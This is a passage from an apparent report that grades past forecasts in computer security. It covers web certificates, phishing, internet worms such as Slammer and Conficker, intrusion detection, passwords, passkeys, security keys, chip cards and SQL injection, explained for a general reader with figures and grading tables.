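The rise began around September 2015, when Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, issued its first certificate. Its certificates are free, and a program on the web server obtains them automatically. To get one for shop.example, the program sends a request to Let's Encrypt, receives a random code and publishes the code on the shop's website. If Let's Encrypt finds the code there, it accepts this as evidence that the applicant controls the site and issues the certificate. ISRG (2025), the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, reported that it had issued a million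 certificates in total by March 2016, and was issuing a million a day by September 2018 and often ten million a day by late 2025.

This arrangement avoids most of the problems that held back PKI in the 1990s. Certificates are free. Each one names a domain, and domain names are already unique, so the authority doesn't have to work out which John Smith a certificate refers to. It vouches only for control of the domain, so its liability is much smaller. Revocation matters less because Let's Encrypt's certificates normally expire after 90 days, and the server's program replaces them before then. Helme found that 77% of the certificates in the 2026 survey lasted between 48 and 90 days. An industry rule has limited new certificates to 200 days since March 2026, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029.

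Let's Encrypt deserves much of the credit, but its spokesperson said in 2018 that it had "catalyzed" the change and was not solely responsible. Browsers also began marking unencrypted pages as "Not secure", and hosting companies such as Squarespace and Shopify integrated free certificates. As with the Windows XP firewall, protection spread when suppliers turned it on for everybody. Certificates did spread, as Diffie had predicted, but only after issuers stopped trying to certify people.

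Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, for which no authority can easily issue a certificate. Thompson and colleagues warned that an attacker needs only one unencrypted page load to send a user to a malicious site. Google announced in October 2025 that, from October 2026, Chrome would ask users for permission before opening unencrypted public sites.

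### Phishing sites with padlocks

A certificate for shop-login.example confirms that its holder controls that address, but it doesn't show the customer that the real shop is at a different one. Ellison and Schneier pointed out in 2000 that nothing compares the name in the certificate with the company logo on the page.

Phishers soon got certificates too. The security company PhishLabs found them on about 5% of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2016 and on 49% two years later (Anderson, *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock*). APWG, the industry group that counts phishing, reported almost three quarters at the end of 2019 and 83% in early 2021. The latest large sample is in *PhiShark2026*, for which Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026) collected certificate data from 95.4% of 33,387 phishing pages between April and August 2026, against 98.6% of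 ordinary pages. They counted any certificate a page supplied and did not report how many were valid, so the figure is not strictly comparable with the older ones. Pelekoudas and colleagues found certificates for only 35.4% of Danish phishing domains, but their database was incomplete and also lacked certificates for 11.9% of Denmark's popular sites.

Free certificates also helped phishers. In the sample by Çolhak and colleagues, 68% of the certificates on phishing sites with their own domains came from Let's Encrypt, against 38% on comparable ordinary sites. Banning phishers from free certificates would probably achieve little, since many own their domains and would pass the same check of domain control at any other certificate authority.

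For years, people looked for the padlock as a sign of safety, although it meant only that the connection was encrypted. Chrome replaced it with a neutral icon in 2023. Certificate authorities also sold "extended validation" certificates, which they issued after checking a company's legal identity. Helme found these on 15,604 popular sites in 2020 and on 4,186 in June 2026, about 0.5% of the sites that responded.

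### Keys without certificates

Gutmann had noted that many organisations don't need certificates for their own users. A bank can store each customer's public key with the account and cancel the key by deleting it. Passkeys, which replace passwords, work this way. When a customer registers with a site, their phone or computer creates a key pair for that site and sends it only the public key. At each login the site sends a random number, which the device signs. No authority has to vouch for the customer. The device also ties each key to the site's address, as the security keys used by Google's staff do, so a fake site at another address can't get a usable signature.

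All these systems depend on calculations that are easy to do but too slow to reverse. In the RSA example, the slow direction is factoring. The public record for factoring an RSA number stood at 829 bits from 2020 until 2026, when it rose to 862 bits and then to 896. RSA keys on the web usually have at least 2,048 bits, far beyond these records, but nobody has proved that factoring such numbers must stay slow.

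### Grades

The claim about eavesdropping came true on the public web. In Chrome, the unencrypted share of page loads fell by about 95% or more, from at least 55% in 2015 to between 1% and 3% on public sites, and the share must have been higher still in the 1990s. About a fifth of Firefox's page loads remain unencrypted, which would justify a rating of only "reduced". But ISRG suspects that many of those go to private company sites, which Firefox's figures do not separate out, so Chrome's figures for public sites fit the claim better. They measure how much an eavesdropper could read, because nobody counts actual eavesdropping.

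Certificates did not stop impersonation. APWG detected about 162,000 phishing sites in the last quarter of 2019 and counted 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025, an average of about 950,000 a quarter. Better reporting may explain part of the rise, but there is no sign of a fall. Some criminals may have turned to phishing because they could no longer read passwords in transit, although no figures show how many. Governments have revived the claim that PKI can prove identity in their national digital identity schemes. Dumitrescu and Pouwelse (2024), in *Failures of public key infrastructure*, found that PKI's old problems persisted in the United Arab Emirates' scheme.

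The grade for email is an inference, drawn because hardly anyone used certificates to encrypt or sign messages. Criminals could still pose as a manager or supplier by email and ask for a bank transfer. The average sum they asked for reached $85,000 in early 2021, according to APWG.

The claim that digital signatures would stop people from denying they had signed cannot be graded, because nobody counted how often people denied their signatures. The US electronic signature law of 2000 accepts many kinds of signature, even a click on a button, so businesses could sign contracts online without certificates.

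| Forecast | Scope | Grade | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKI will stop eavesdropping (sellers, late 1990s) | Public websites | Ended, about 20 years after the forecast | 1–3% of Chrome page loads unencrypted in 2025 |
| PKI will prove identity online (sellers, late 1990s) | Websites and their users | Not reduced | Most phishing sites have certificates, and phishing counts have risen |
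| PKI will secure email (analysts, 2000) | Business email | Not reduced | Email programs had the feature, but hardly anyone used it |
| PKI will give signatures nobody can deny (sellers and lawmakers, from the mid-1990s) | Online contracts | Unscorable | No count of denied signatures |
| Companies will widely adopt PKI within two years (analysts, 1999) | Companies | Failed, but names no class to grade | Sellers were closing or dropping the name by 2002 |

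## Forecasts that attackers would overwhelm the internet, 1995 to 2009

Nearly all the forecasts so far were of better protection, and most were too optimistic. They are a poor guide to the opposite forecast, that AI will let attackers overwhelm the people who defend software. The failures of firewalls and certificates make that forecast seem plausible, because each failure left attackers an opening. A better comparison is with earlier forecasts of disaster, such as the one Hoare found to be wrong, that large programs would collapse under their own errors.

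Forecasts of harm need different grades, because a harm can occur and later diminish. "Happened" means the event took place. "Happened and passed" means the harm occurred and then diminished as people adapted. "Did not happen" means nothing matching the forecast had occurred by December 2026.

### SATAN, April 1995

SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, was a free program by the security specialists Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema. It examined the services that a network's computers offered and reported weaknesses. Administrators could use it to check their own networks, but intruders could also use it to find weaknesses in other people's.

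Farmer and Venema announced in March 1995 that they would release SATAN on 5 April. Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026) collected the reactions. Donn Parker, a veteran security expert, expected the internet to be "completely wrecked in a sea of information anarchy". Paul Cubbage of the research company Dataquest compared the release to mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 random addresses. Farmer also expected serious damage to some people, but thought that administrators would close their security holes once they could see them. His employer, Silicon Graphics, fired him.

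People downloaded more than 10,000 copies within a few weeks. By 9 April someone was celebrating that the internet had "survived another mega hype negative story", in a message quoted by Klaus (1995) in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*. A month after the release, Parker conceded that the disaster had not come, but suggested it was only a matter of time.

The CERT Coordination Center, which collected reports of break-ins, recorded 1,334 incidents in 1993, 2,341 in 1994 and 2,412 in 1995. Annual growth fell from 75% in 1994 to 3% in 1995, the year SATAN was released. CERT warned against reading too much into the slowdown, because other response teams had begun taking reports, experienced sites were handling repeat incidents themselves, and its own staff were better at recognising when several reports described the same incident.

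Howard (1998), in *Security Incidents on the Internet*, reconstructed 4,299 incidents from CERT's records for 1989 to 1995 and found that the number fell slightly in 1995. Break-ins had grown more slowly than the internet. Scanners like SATAN were recorded in only 2.6% of the incidents, although only 18% had any tool recorded.

Attacks did continue. CERT's manager, Pethia, told a Senate committee in June 1996 that even "technically naive" intruders could now scan the internet for particular vulnerabilities. This worsened an existing problem, but it was nothing like the wreck that Parker had forecast. Farmer's hopes were disappointed too. When he used SATAN to audit thousands of websites in 1996, he found vulnerabilities that their owners had not patched.

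### The electronic Pearl Harbor

Winn Schwartau, a security writer, warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991, according to *Winn Schwartau* in the Journal of Information Warfare. Ronald Gove of the contractor SAIC gave a similar warning in 1995, that an attacker would need only "a PC, a modem, a little skill and a lot of patience", according to Elon University's collection of old predictions. The director of the CIA used the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" in June 1996, according to Techdirt's *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf*, and officials were still using it in 2011.

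Most versions of this forecast were too vague to test. Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, was more specific in 2012. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'* quoted him as warning of an attack that would cause physical destruction and loss of life, and "paralyze and shock the nation". No cyberattack on the United States has had those effects.

The early warnings rested on weak figures. One was an estimate of 250,000 intrusions into the Pentagon's computers in 1995. *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, a sceptical 1998 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, explained that officials had received about 500 reports and multiplied by 500, assuming that victims reported only 0.2% of intrusions. Howard cited two other government estimates of the reporting rate for attacks, 0.7% and 12.5%, which would imply about 70,000 intrusions or only 4,000 from the same 500 reports.

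The article also pointed out that some of those raising the alarm stood to gain from it. SAIC, Gove's employer, sold consulting services on information warfare, and one of its executives was a primary author of a 1997 report that urged the Pentagon to spend $580 million on computer security research.

The Pentagon's best evidence was a 1997 exercise in which about 35 people played the attackers. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said they had proved they knew how to take down the country's power system, though they did not do it. The Pentagon kept the proof secret, so outsiders could not check it.

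The warnings also had no deadline, so they can't be proved wrong, even if they haven't come true so far. Infowarrior's *Stop saying 'cyber Pearl Harbor'* quotes a commentator who pointed out that a prediction can be wrong for years and still come true.

### The mathematics of a fast worm

*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) made a testable forecast. The paper began with Code Red, a worm that had infected about 360,000 web servers on 19 July 2001. Each infected server tried random internet addresses and infected any vulnerable servers it found, which then did the same.

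Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and let *K* be the number of new victims that each infected machine finds per hour at the start. Later in the outbreak, some of the machines it finds are already infected, and only the share 1 − *a* are new. The infected share therefore grows at the rate

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Code Red's *K* was about 1.8. When 1% of the vulnerable machines were infected, the infected share was growing by 1.8 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1.8 percentage points an hour. At 50%, it was growing by 45 points an hour. At 99%, growth had slowed to 1.8 points again because few uninfected machines were left.

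Solving the equation gives the time the worm needs to go from a share *a₀* to a share *a₁*:

time = [ln(a₁/(1 − a₁)) − ln(a₀/(1 − a₀))] / K

By this calculation, an infection takes (2.2 + 12.8)/1.8, or about 8.3 hours, to spread from one machine out of 360,000 to 90% of them. The first 10,000 infections take about 5.1 of those hours.

An attacker can shorten the outbreak by scanning faster, or by skipping the slow start with a "hit list" of, say, 10,000 vulnerable machines prepared before the worm is released. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so with 300,000 vulnerable machines, roughly one random attempt in 14,000 succeeds. A worm that makes 100 attempts a second then has a *K* of about 25 per hour.

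The table gives the equation's results for these cases and for Slammer, the worm that arrived in January 2003.

| Worm | K per hour | Machines infected at the start | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 1.8 | 1 of 360,000 | 8.3 hours |
| 100 attempts a second | 25 | 1 of 300,000 | 35 minutes |
| 100 attempts a second, with a hit list | 25 | 10,000 of 300,000 | 13 minutes |
| Slammer, from its early growth | 294 | 1 of 75,000 | 2.7 minutes |

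Staniford and colleagues also simulated a worm with a hit list and a method for avoiding repeated attempts on the same address. It infected nearly every vulnerable machine in about 15 minutes, and they named it the "Warhol worm", after Andy Warhol's remark about fifteen minutes of fame. They thought a "flash worm" with a complete list of targets in advance could finish in under thirty seconds. In 2004 the same three researchers and a colleague revised the estimate to 510 milliseconds to infect 95% of a million machines, as quoted by Granneman in *The math behind Flash Worms*.

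### Slammer

Slammer began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a buffer overflow in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reported in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. The equation's estimate of 2.7 minutes is too short because the equation assumes that *K* stays constant, but Slammer's copies soon clogged the networks they needed to spread. At its peak rate, the worm would have scanned 90% of the internet in just over ten minutes.

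Code Red had to wait for each target to answer, but Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. The forecasters were right about the speed, although the worm reached it without their most elaborate techniques, such as a hit list.

The forecasters were also right that people could not react in time. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, long after it had infected almost every machine it could. Slammer disabled some cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre, and airlines cancelled flights. But *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the networks of most companies that run the internet's main links stayed stable. The worm carried no instructions to do damage. According to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, Weaver, one of the forecasters,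 noted that a slightly larger version could have erased the infected machines' hard drives.

Slammer was one of a series of worms that included Code Red, Blaster and Sasser. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) cites Tom Johansmeyer's estimate that the series caused over $250 billion in losses (in 2025 dollars) between 1999 and 2004, or about $42 billion a year. Healey helped run the response at an investment bank that cut itself off from the internet for a week because of Slammer.

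The losses pushed Microsoft to improve Windows security. According to Scott Shapiro's book *Fancy Bear Goes Phishing*, quoted by Healey, 8,500 employees stopped developing new Windows features while security engineers spent two months retraining staff to design secure software. Microsoft also turned on XP's firewall by default. In October 2008, it patched a serious Windows flaw that specialists considered the first in several years to be well suited to a worm.

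### Conficker and 1 April 2009

The Conficker worm followed in November 2008, infecting computers whose owners had not installed the patch. One security company estimated that about 30% of Windows machines still lacked it in January 2009. Each infected machine generated a list of 250 web addresses a day and checked them for instructions, so the worm's unknown author needed to register only one of them. The defenders worked out the lists in advance and registered the addresses first.

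The worm's author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day, under more than 100 national and other domains, from 1 April 2009. In March Phillip Porras, a researcher at SRI International who had analysed the worm, told the New York Times that in the worst case it could "disrupt not just countries, but the Internet itself". Television and newspapers focused their coverage on 1 April.

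Microsoft's *April 1 2009 and Conficker* (2009) reported no new attacks that day and warned that the risk would continue. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), an account written for the US government, found that the defenders had not expected a catastrophe that day and had worried about the press coverage.

On 7 April the author did use the worm. Infected machines passed one another a program for sending spam and a fake antivirus product meant to trick users into paying for it. The package removed itself on 3 May, which led some researchers to think the author had rented the machines to criminals. A year after the worm's release, its older versions were still on 5 to 13 million computers. Staniford and colleagues had warned in 2002 that an attacker could gain control of a million machines, or perhaps ten million. They were right about the scale, although defenders kept the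 author from controlling most of Conficker's machines.

### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

When a predicted harm does not occur, people who warned of it often say that others prevented it by heeding the warning. In this situation, known as the prevention paradox, a successful warning removes the evidence that it was right. One way to test the claim is to check whether the harm occurred where people ignored the warning.

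SATAN's critics can't use this defence. Farmer's audit found that many owners had left their sites unpatched, yet attackers did not overwhelm the internet. Slammer caused harm despite the warnings. Microsoft had issued a patch in July 2002, and Staniford and colleagues had published their forecast that year, but 75,000 machines were still vulnerable in January 2003.

Attacks had more effect than warnings. When Code Red became active again on 1 August 2001, its *K* was only 0.7. The worm's code had not changed, so the number of vulnerable machines must have fallen to about 39% of the July figure. Administrators had apparently fixed more than half of the machines that were vulnerable in July within 11 days. Microsoft's changes also came after years of damage, and they probably helped end the run of big worms.

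Conficker is the best case for the reply. The defenders blocked the addresses, and nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought this had kept the author from controlling the worm's machines, but the interviewees were the defenders. Two addresses were left unblocked by mistake in March, and nearly a million machines received the new version, which could pass on orders without web addresses. Staniford and colleagues had considered a million machines enough for "enormous damage", but the worm's author used them for spam and fake software. The publicity may have frightened the author into doing something smaller, but nobody knows.

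A simpler explanation is that attackers seldom want the internet to collapse. Grossman (2026), in *The AI Vulnerability Surge That Doesn't Change a Thing*, argued that criminals are running a business and have used only 1% to 2% of known vulnerabilities. His company sells help in picking out the flaws that matter, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. It fits Conficker well, since an author who rents out infected machines needs a working internet. It fits Slammer badly, because its author gained nothing obvious, and it offers no reassurance about an attacker who does want destruction.

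### Grades

The forecasters were more accurate about what attackers could do than about what would follow. This report counts Moore and colleagues' advice to treat fast worms as "standard tools" as a forecast that such worms would keep appearing.

| Forecast | Grade | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SATAN will wreck the internet (Parker, 1995) | Did not happen | Reported incidents rose 3% in 1995, after 75% in 1994 |
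| An electronic Pearl Harbor (Schwartau, 1991, and many others) | Did not happen, but has no deadline | No cyberattack has paralysed the United States |
| Worms can infect most vulnerable machines within minutes (Staniford and colleagues, 2002) | Happened | Slammer infected over 90% in ten minutes |
| One attacker can infect millions of machines (Staniford and colleagues, 2002) | Happened | Conficker was on 5 to 13 million computers a year after its release |
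| Fast worms will be a standard tool (Moore and colleagues, 2003) | Happened and passed | Big worms continued into 2004, then became rare |
| Conficker could disrupt the internet itself (Porras, 2009) | Did not happen | Its only known use was for spam and fake antivirus software |

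## Passwords, intrusion detection, card fraud and SQL injection, from 2003

People remember bold forecasts, and many of those about security failed. A record of famous forecasts also leaves out many successes, because engineers who close off one kind of attack inside one company rarely announce beforehand that they will. Two widely noticed forecasts from 2003 and 2004, about intrusion detection and passwords, did not come true as announced. Security keys, chip cards and a safer way of writing database queries got much less attention, but each sharply reduced one narrow class of problem.

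### Intrusion detection, "obsolete by 2005"

An intrusion detection system watches network traffic and raises an alarm when something resembles an attack, and a person then decides what to do. On 11 June 2003 Gartner, which advises businesses on buying technology, called these systems a market failure and forecast that they would be obsolete by 2005. Bekker (2003), in *Gartner*, listed the company's reasons: the systems raised false alarms and missed real attacks, needed constant watching, made responding to incidents laborious, and could not keep up with networks faster than 600 megabits a second.

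False alarms are a serious problem for intrusion detection systems because attacks are rare. Suppose a network handles a million connections a day, of which ten are attacks, and the system wrongly flags one harmless connection in a thousand. Staff would get about 1,000 false alarms a day and at most ten real ones.

Richard Stiennon, the Gartner analyst responsible for the forecast, expected firewalls to take over intrusion detection by inspecting the contents of traffic and blocking anything malicious. By September Gartner had softened its position. TaoSecurity (2003), a security blog, quoted its new advice to keep detecting intrusions but stop buying stand-alone detection systems. Gartner expected most large companies to use their firewalls to detect intrusions by 2006.

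The sellers' best objection was that blocking makes false alarms more harmful. A false alarm alone wastes a few minutes, but a firewall that blocks a genuine bank transfer stops business. A Symantec manager told Sterlicchi (2004), in *IDS and Gartner*, that large banks worried about accidentally blocking "a million dollar second of processing". Andre Yee, who ran a company selling detection systems, replied with his own forecast that industry analysts would disappear by 2005 because of "excessive false positives". Stiennon was largely unrepentant. He had expected people to complain that Gartner was late in pointing out something so obvious.

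Gartner was still publishing a buyer's guide to these systems 14 years after its deadline. In that guide, *Market Guide for Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, Lawson and Watts (2019) wrote that firewalls were "absorbing" the systems at the edge of the network, but that the specialised products still detected attacks best. The market moved in the direction Stiennon predicted, but far more slowly than he expected.

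### Gates on passwords

In February 2004, a month after forecasting the end of spam, Bill Gates told a security conference in San Francisco that "over time, people are going to rely less and less on passwords". He said that people reuse passwords and write them down, so they are no good for protecting anything important. ZDNet headlined its report *Gates predicts death of the password*, but Gates did not say that passwords would disappear, and the words quoted gave no date. One alternative at the time was SecurID, a device that shows a constantly changing number for the user to type in along with a password.

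In *The Quest to Replace Passwords* (2012), Bonneau, Herley and colleagues examined why such alternatives had not caught on. They scored 35 proposed replacements on 25 benefits that an ideal login method would have. Eight benefits concern ease of use, such as having nothing to remember and nothing to carry. Six concern deployment, such as costing almost nothing per user and working with existing browsers. The other 11 concern security, such as resisting phishing and staying secure after a leak at another website. They rated each scheme as offering, almost offering or not offering each benefit.

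No scheme came close to offering all 25 benefits, and none kept every benefit of passwords. A device like SecurID, for example, adds security, but users have to carry it, and at $20 each, devices for a free website with a million users would cost $20 million. The researchers warned against simply adding up the scores, because some benefits matter more than others and their importance depends on the website. They thought many academic proposals had failed because their designers considered too few practical constraints.

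Some of the same researchers later forecast, in *Passwords and the Evolution of Imperfect Authentication* (Bonneau, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2016), that passwords would stay useful "for the foreseeable future", and so far they have. The paper described how large websites cope with weak passwords by combining them with many other signals when judging a login. The 2012 paper won an award in May 2026, when Gardner (2026) described passwords as "far from dead".

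Passkeys, which are key pairs stored on a phone or computer, remove several of the old obstacles. Most people already carry a phone, so they have nothing extra to buy or carry. *Is FIDO2 the Kingslayer of User Authentication?*, a 2020 study of the standard passkeys are based on, found that it offered more of the 25 benefits than any other alternative to passwords. It was not yet clear whether people would accept the standard, and the study investigated this with 94 participants.

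Many people now have passkeys but don't use them for most logins. In October 2025 the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, published figures from companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On average, 93% of their accounts could use a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of sign-ins used one. *The State of Passkeys 2026* (FIDO Alliance, 2026) found that 75% of 11,000 consumers in ten countries had set up at least one. Among 1,400 organisations with 500 or more employees, 30% reported that their staff most often signed in with a passkey method, and 57% reported that their staff most often used a method that phishers can defeat.

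Counts of actual logins are lower than the survey figures. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reported data from Dashlane, which makes a program for storing passwords and passkeys. Passkeys accounted for 28% of its users' logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay. Both Dashlane and the FIDO Alliance promote passkeys, and Dashlane's users may not be typical. Even specialists have been slow to switch. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a survey of 1,890 technology and security professionals. It found that 87% knew about passkeys, but the most common way to sign in to work was a username and password, at 43%.

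A passkey prevents phishing only if the website stops accepting the password. If the site accepts both, criminals can send the customer to a fake page that asks for the password, and then log in with it. The share of people with a passkey therefore overstates how many are protected from phishing. Few companies have forced users to switch, though LY Corporation has set a deadline of spring 2027 for users of Yahoo Japan.

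### Security keys at Google

Google did require its own staff to switch to security keys. A security key is a small device, usually plugged into a USB port, that holds key pairs and signs with them when its owner presses a button. Before 2017, Google's employees had used passwords with one-time codes from a phone app.

Phishers can get past one-time codes. Suppose a company's login page is at mail.example, and an employee follows a link to a copy at mail-login.example. The employee types in the password and the code. The phishers' server immediately enters both on the real page, and the phishers are logged in.

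The same trick fails against a security key:

1. When the employee registered the key with the company, the key created a key pair for mail.example.
2. The criminals start a login on the real page, receive the random number that the key has to sign, and send it to the fake page.
3. The employee's browser passes the number to the key, along with the address of the page it is showing, mail-login.example.
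4. The key has no key pair for that address, so it cannot produce a signature that the real site would accept.

The employee can believe the fake page completely and still have nothing useful to give the criminals. Pogorelec described the advantage as moving the check from the reader's eye to the key. This helps because readers are poor judges of who wrote a message. When professionals in that survey saw two messages about a staff handbook, one by a person and one by AI, only 36% correctly picked the human one. ImperialViolet's *Security Keys* (2018) added that a criminal on the telephone can realistically talk somebody into reading out a six-digit code, but not a binary signature.

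Google first tried the keys on a smaller scale. *Security Keys*, by Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, analysed a two-year deployment that began inside the company and reported that security and user satisfaction improved. Google began requiring the keys in early 2017. In July 2018 it told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that none of its more than 85,000 employees had been successfully phished on a work account since the requirement began, and that it had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers". At the $20 retail price of a basic key, buying one for each employee would have cost about $1.7 million.

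This is Google's own statement, and it covers only about 18 months. Sophos News' *Google hasn’t suffered an employee phishing compromise in over a year* (2018) cautioned that the statement didn't rule out every theft by phishers. Google also gave no figure for takeovers before 2017, so outsiders can't calculate how far they fell. But Google's 85,000 employees are attractive targets, and zero takeovers is the result to expect from the design.

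A reader of the KrebsOnSecurity article objected that the keys would only push attackers towards malicious software and other methods. Brian Krebs, who wrote it, agreed that the keys did not solve everything and asked whether that made them not worth using. Google's statement did not cover other kinds of attack, so it can't show whether attackers switched to them.

### Chip cards

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds data that never changes. A criminal who copies the stripe can write the data onto a blank card and use it in shops. A chip contains a secret key that never leaves it, and uses the key to calculate a new code for each payment. A code recorded from one payment won't work for the next. But online shops ask only for the numbers on the card, so the chip doesn't protect those payments.

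In October 2015, the American card networks began charging the cost of counterfeit fraud to whichever of the shop or the bank had not moved to chips, which gave both a reason to upgrade. Visa (2019) reported that the number of US merchant locations accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in June 2019, about 80% of storefronts. Between September 2015 and March 2019, the value of counterfeit fraud fell by 87% at merchants that had completed the upgrade and by 62% at all US merchants. The 62% figure is the better measure of the whole class because it includes shops where a copied magnetic stripe still worked.

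Some card fraud continued as chip use spread. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) uses a Federal Reserve survey of the card networks to compare 2015 with 2016, when the share of in-person spending that used chips rose from 3.2% to 26.4%.

| US card payments | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | −21% |
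| Remote fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | +34% |
| Total (calculated) | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion | +6% |
| In-person fraud per $10,000 spent | $12.17 | $9.34 | −23% |
| Remote fraud per $10,000 spent | $15.45 | $18.71 | +21% |

Part of the rise in remote fraud could reflect more online shopping. Remote spending, estimated by dividing fraud by the fraud rate, grew from about $2.20 trillion to $2.44 trillion. At the 2015 rate, the larger amount would have produced $3.77 billion of fraud, so the higher rate added about $0.80 billion. By the same calculation, the lower rate for in-person payments saved about $0.88 billion. The higher remote rate therefore offset about 90% of the in-person saving.

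These figures are the clearest measurement of displacement in the record so far, because they give dollar amounts for both card copying, which criminals abandoned, and remote fraud, which they moved to. Some of the rise in remote fraud might have happened even if criminals had not given up copying cards, since card fraud was already growing faster than card spending between 2012 and 2015, before chips were common.

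Chips also do not stop a thief who has the original card. A PIN helps. In 2015, fraud came to $3.99 per $10,000 of in-person payments and cash withdrawals made with a PIN, compared with $12.78 per $10,000 of in-person payments made without one. The Federal Reserve (2018) put fraud with lost or stolen cards at $0.81 billion in 2016, compared with $2.62 billion for counterfeit cards and $3.46 billion for stolen account numbers.

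Britain introduced chip cards with PINs about ten years before the United States, and Which? reported that remote fraud has long been its main form of card fraud. Remote fraud cases rose 13% in 2025 to a record 3.2 million, and losses rose 3% to £423.5 million, or about £130 a case, according to figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, republished by NoCash. Which? reported that one-time codes had deterred criminals only briefly. UK Finance said criminals trick victims into revealing the codes, then use them to make payments or add the victims' cards to digital wallets.

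### One codebase without SQL injection

The web shop's search box is open to SQL injection because the program builds each database command by joining pieces of text, with a visitor's search in the middle:

```
"SELECT name, description FROM products WHERE name = '" + search + "'"
```

If the visitor types `lamp`, the database looks for a product with that name. But the visitor could type this instead:

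```
x' UNION SELECT email, phone FROM customers --
```

The quotation mark after the x ends the product name early. The database treats the rest as part of the command, adds every customer's email address and telephone number to the results, and ignores what follows the two dashes. The program did not mark where the shop's command stopped and the visitor's text began, so the database had no way to separate them.

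A parameterised query keeps them separate:

```
SQLExecute("SELECT name, description FROM products WHERE name = ?", [search])
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The database determines what the command does before it processes the visitor's text, and treats that text only as a value to compare with product names. It therefore searches for a product whose name matches the text of the attack, and finds none.

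In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, an essay about the flood of flaws that AI is finding, Alex Gaynor, a security engineer who now works for Anthropic, recalled helping a team with an old program of a few hundred thousand lines. Every database command in it was open to SQL injection. The team wrote one function, SQLExecute, that takes a command and a list of values, and changed every query in the program to use it instead of checking the commands one at a time. They made many of the changes with a simple search-and-replace pattern.

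An automatic check then rejected any new code that reached the database without using the safe function. The check also required the command to be fixed text written by the programmer, because otherwise somebody could have added a visitor's text to the command before passing it to the safe function, which would have brought the flaw back. One engineer recalls that the work fixed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two and that they stayed fixed. There is no published count, but the explanation doesn't depend on the exact number, because the check blocks the unsafe method everywhere in the program.

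Other companies' programs did not have that check. In May 2023 a criminal gang used a previously unknown SQL injection flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a commercial file-transfer program, to steal data from a large number of organisations. Parameterised queries had been available for many years. The breach shows that a widely used product still lacked a well-known remedy that is easy to apply, though one case can't show how common the flaw still is.

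### Why these measures worked

Each measure dealt with a narrow class of problem: logins to one company's accounts, copied cards in shops, and injected commands in one program. Each made the attack fail by design, without anybody having to notice it. In each case one party could impose the change, because Google could order its staff to use the keys, the card networks could decide who paid for fraud, and Gaynor's team controlled all the code.

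Designing a system to prevent an attack is not enough unless someone can require its use. Passkeys defeat phishing in the same way as Google's keys, but thousands of websites each decide whether to keep passwords. The American government could have created a market for Digital's security kernel, but its agencies kept waiving their own requirements. A measure also covers only the systems controlled by whoever imposes it, so Gaynor's team could end SQL injection in its own program while MOVEit's customers remained exposed.

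These examples are here because they worked. Companies that tried equally narrow measures and failed have little reason to publicise it, so we can't tell from these examples how often such measures succeed.

### Grades

None of the three successes followed a published, dated forecast, so their grades measure the technologies and not anybody's foresight.

| Forecast or measure | Scope | Grade | Deciding evidence |
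|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection systems will be obsolete by 2005 (Gartner, 2003) | Company networks | Failed, but names no class to grade | Gartner still published a buyer's guide in 2019 |
| People will rely less and less on passwords (Gates, 2004) | None stated | Unscorable | No date, and no class of problem |
| Passwords will stay useful for the foreseeable future (Bonneau and colleagues, 2016) | Large websites | Held so far, but names no class to grade | Passkeys were 28% of Dashlane users' Google logins in 2026 |
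| Security keys (from 2017) | Google's staff accounts | Ended, by Google's account | No known takeovers among 85,000 staff by July 2018 |
| Chip cards (from 2015) | Counterfeit fraud at US merchants | Reduced, with displacement to remote fraud | Down 62% by March 2019, by Visa's count |
| A single safe query function | SQL injection in one program | Ended, by Gaynor's account | Thousands of flaws fixed, and a check against new ones |
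| Parameterised queries | SQL injection in all software | Unscorable | No usable count, but criminals exploited the flaw in MOVEit in 2023 |

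## Blockchain, from 2015

Security keys and chip cards worked because one party could impose them, but blockchains are for groups with nobody in charge. A blockchain is a ledger, or list of records, that many computers keep jointly, and its design makes old records very hard to change or delete. The best-known one belongs to Bitcoin, a digital currency launched in 2009. From about 2015, companies promised that the same method would protect votes, diamonds, shipping documents and much else.

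### Spending the same coin twice

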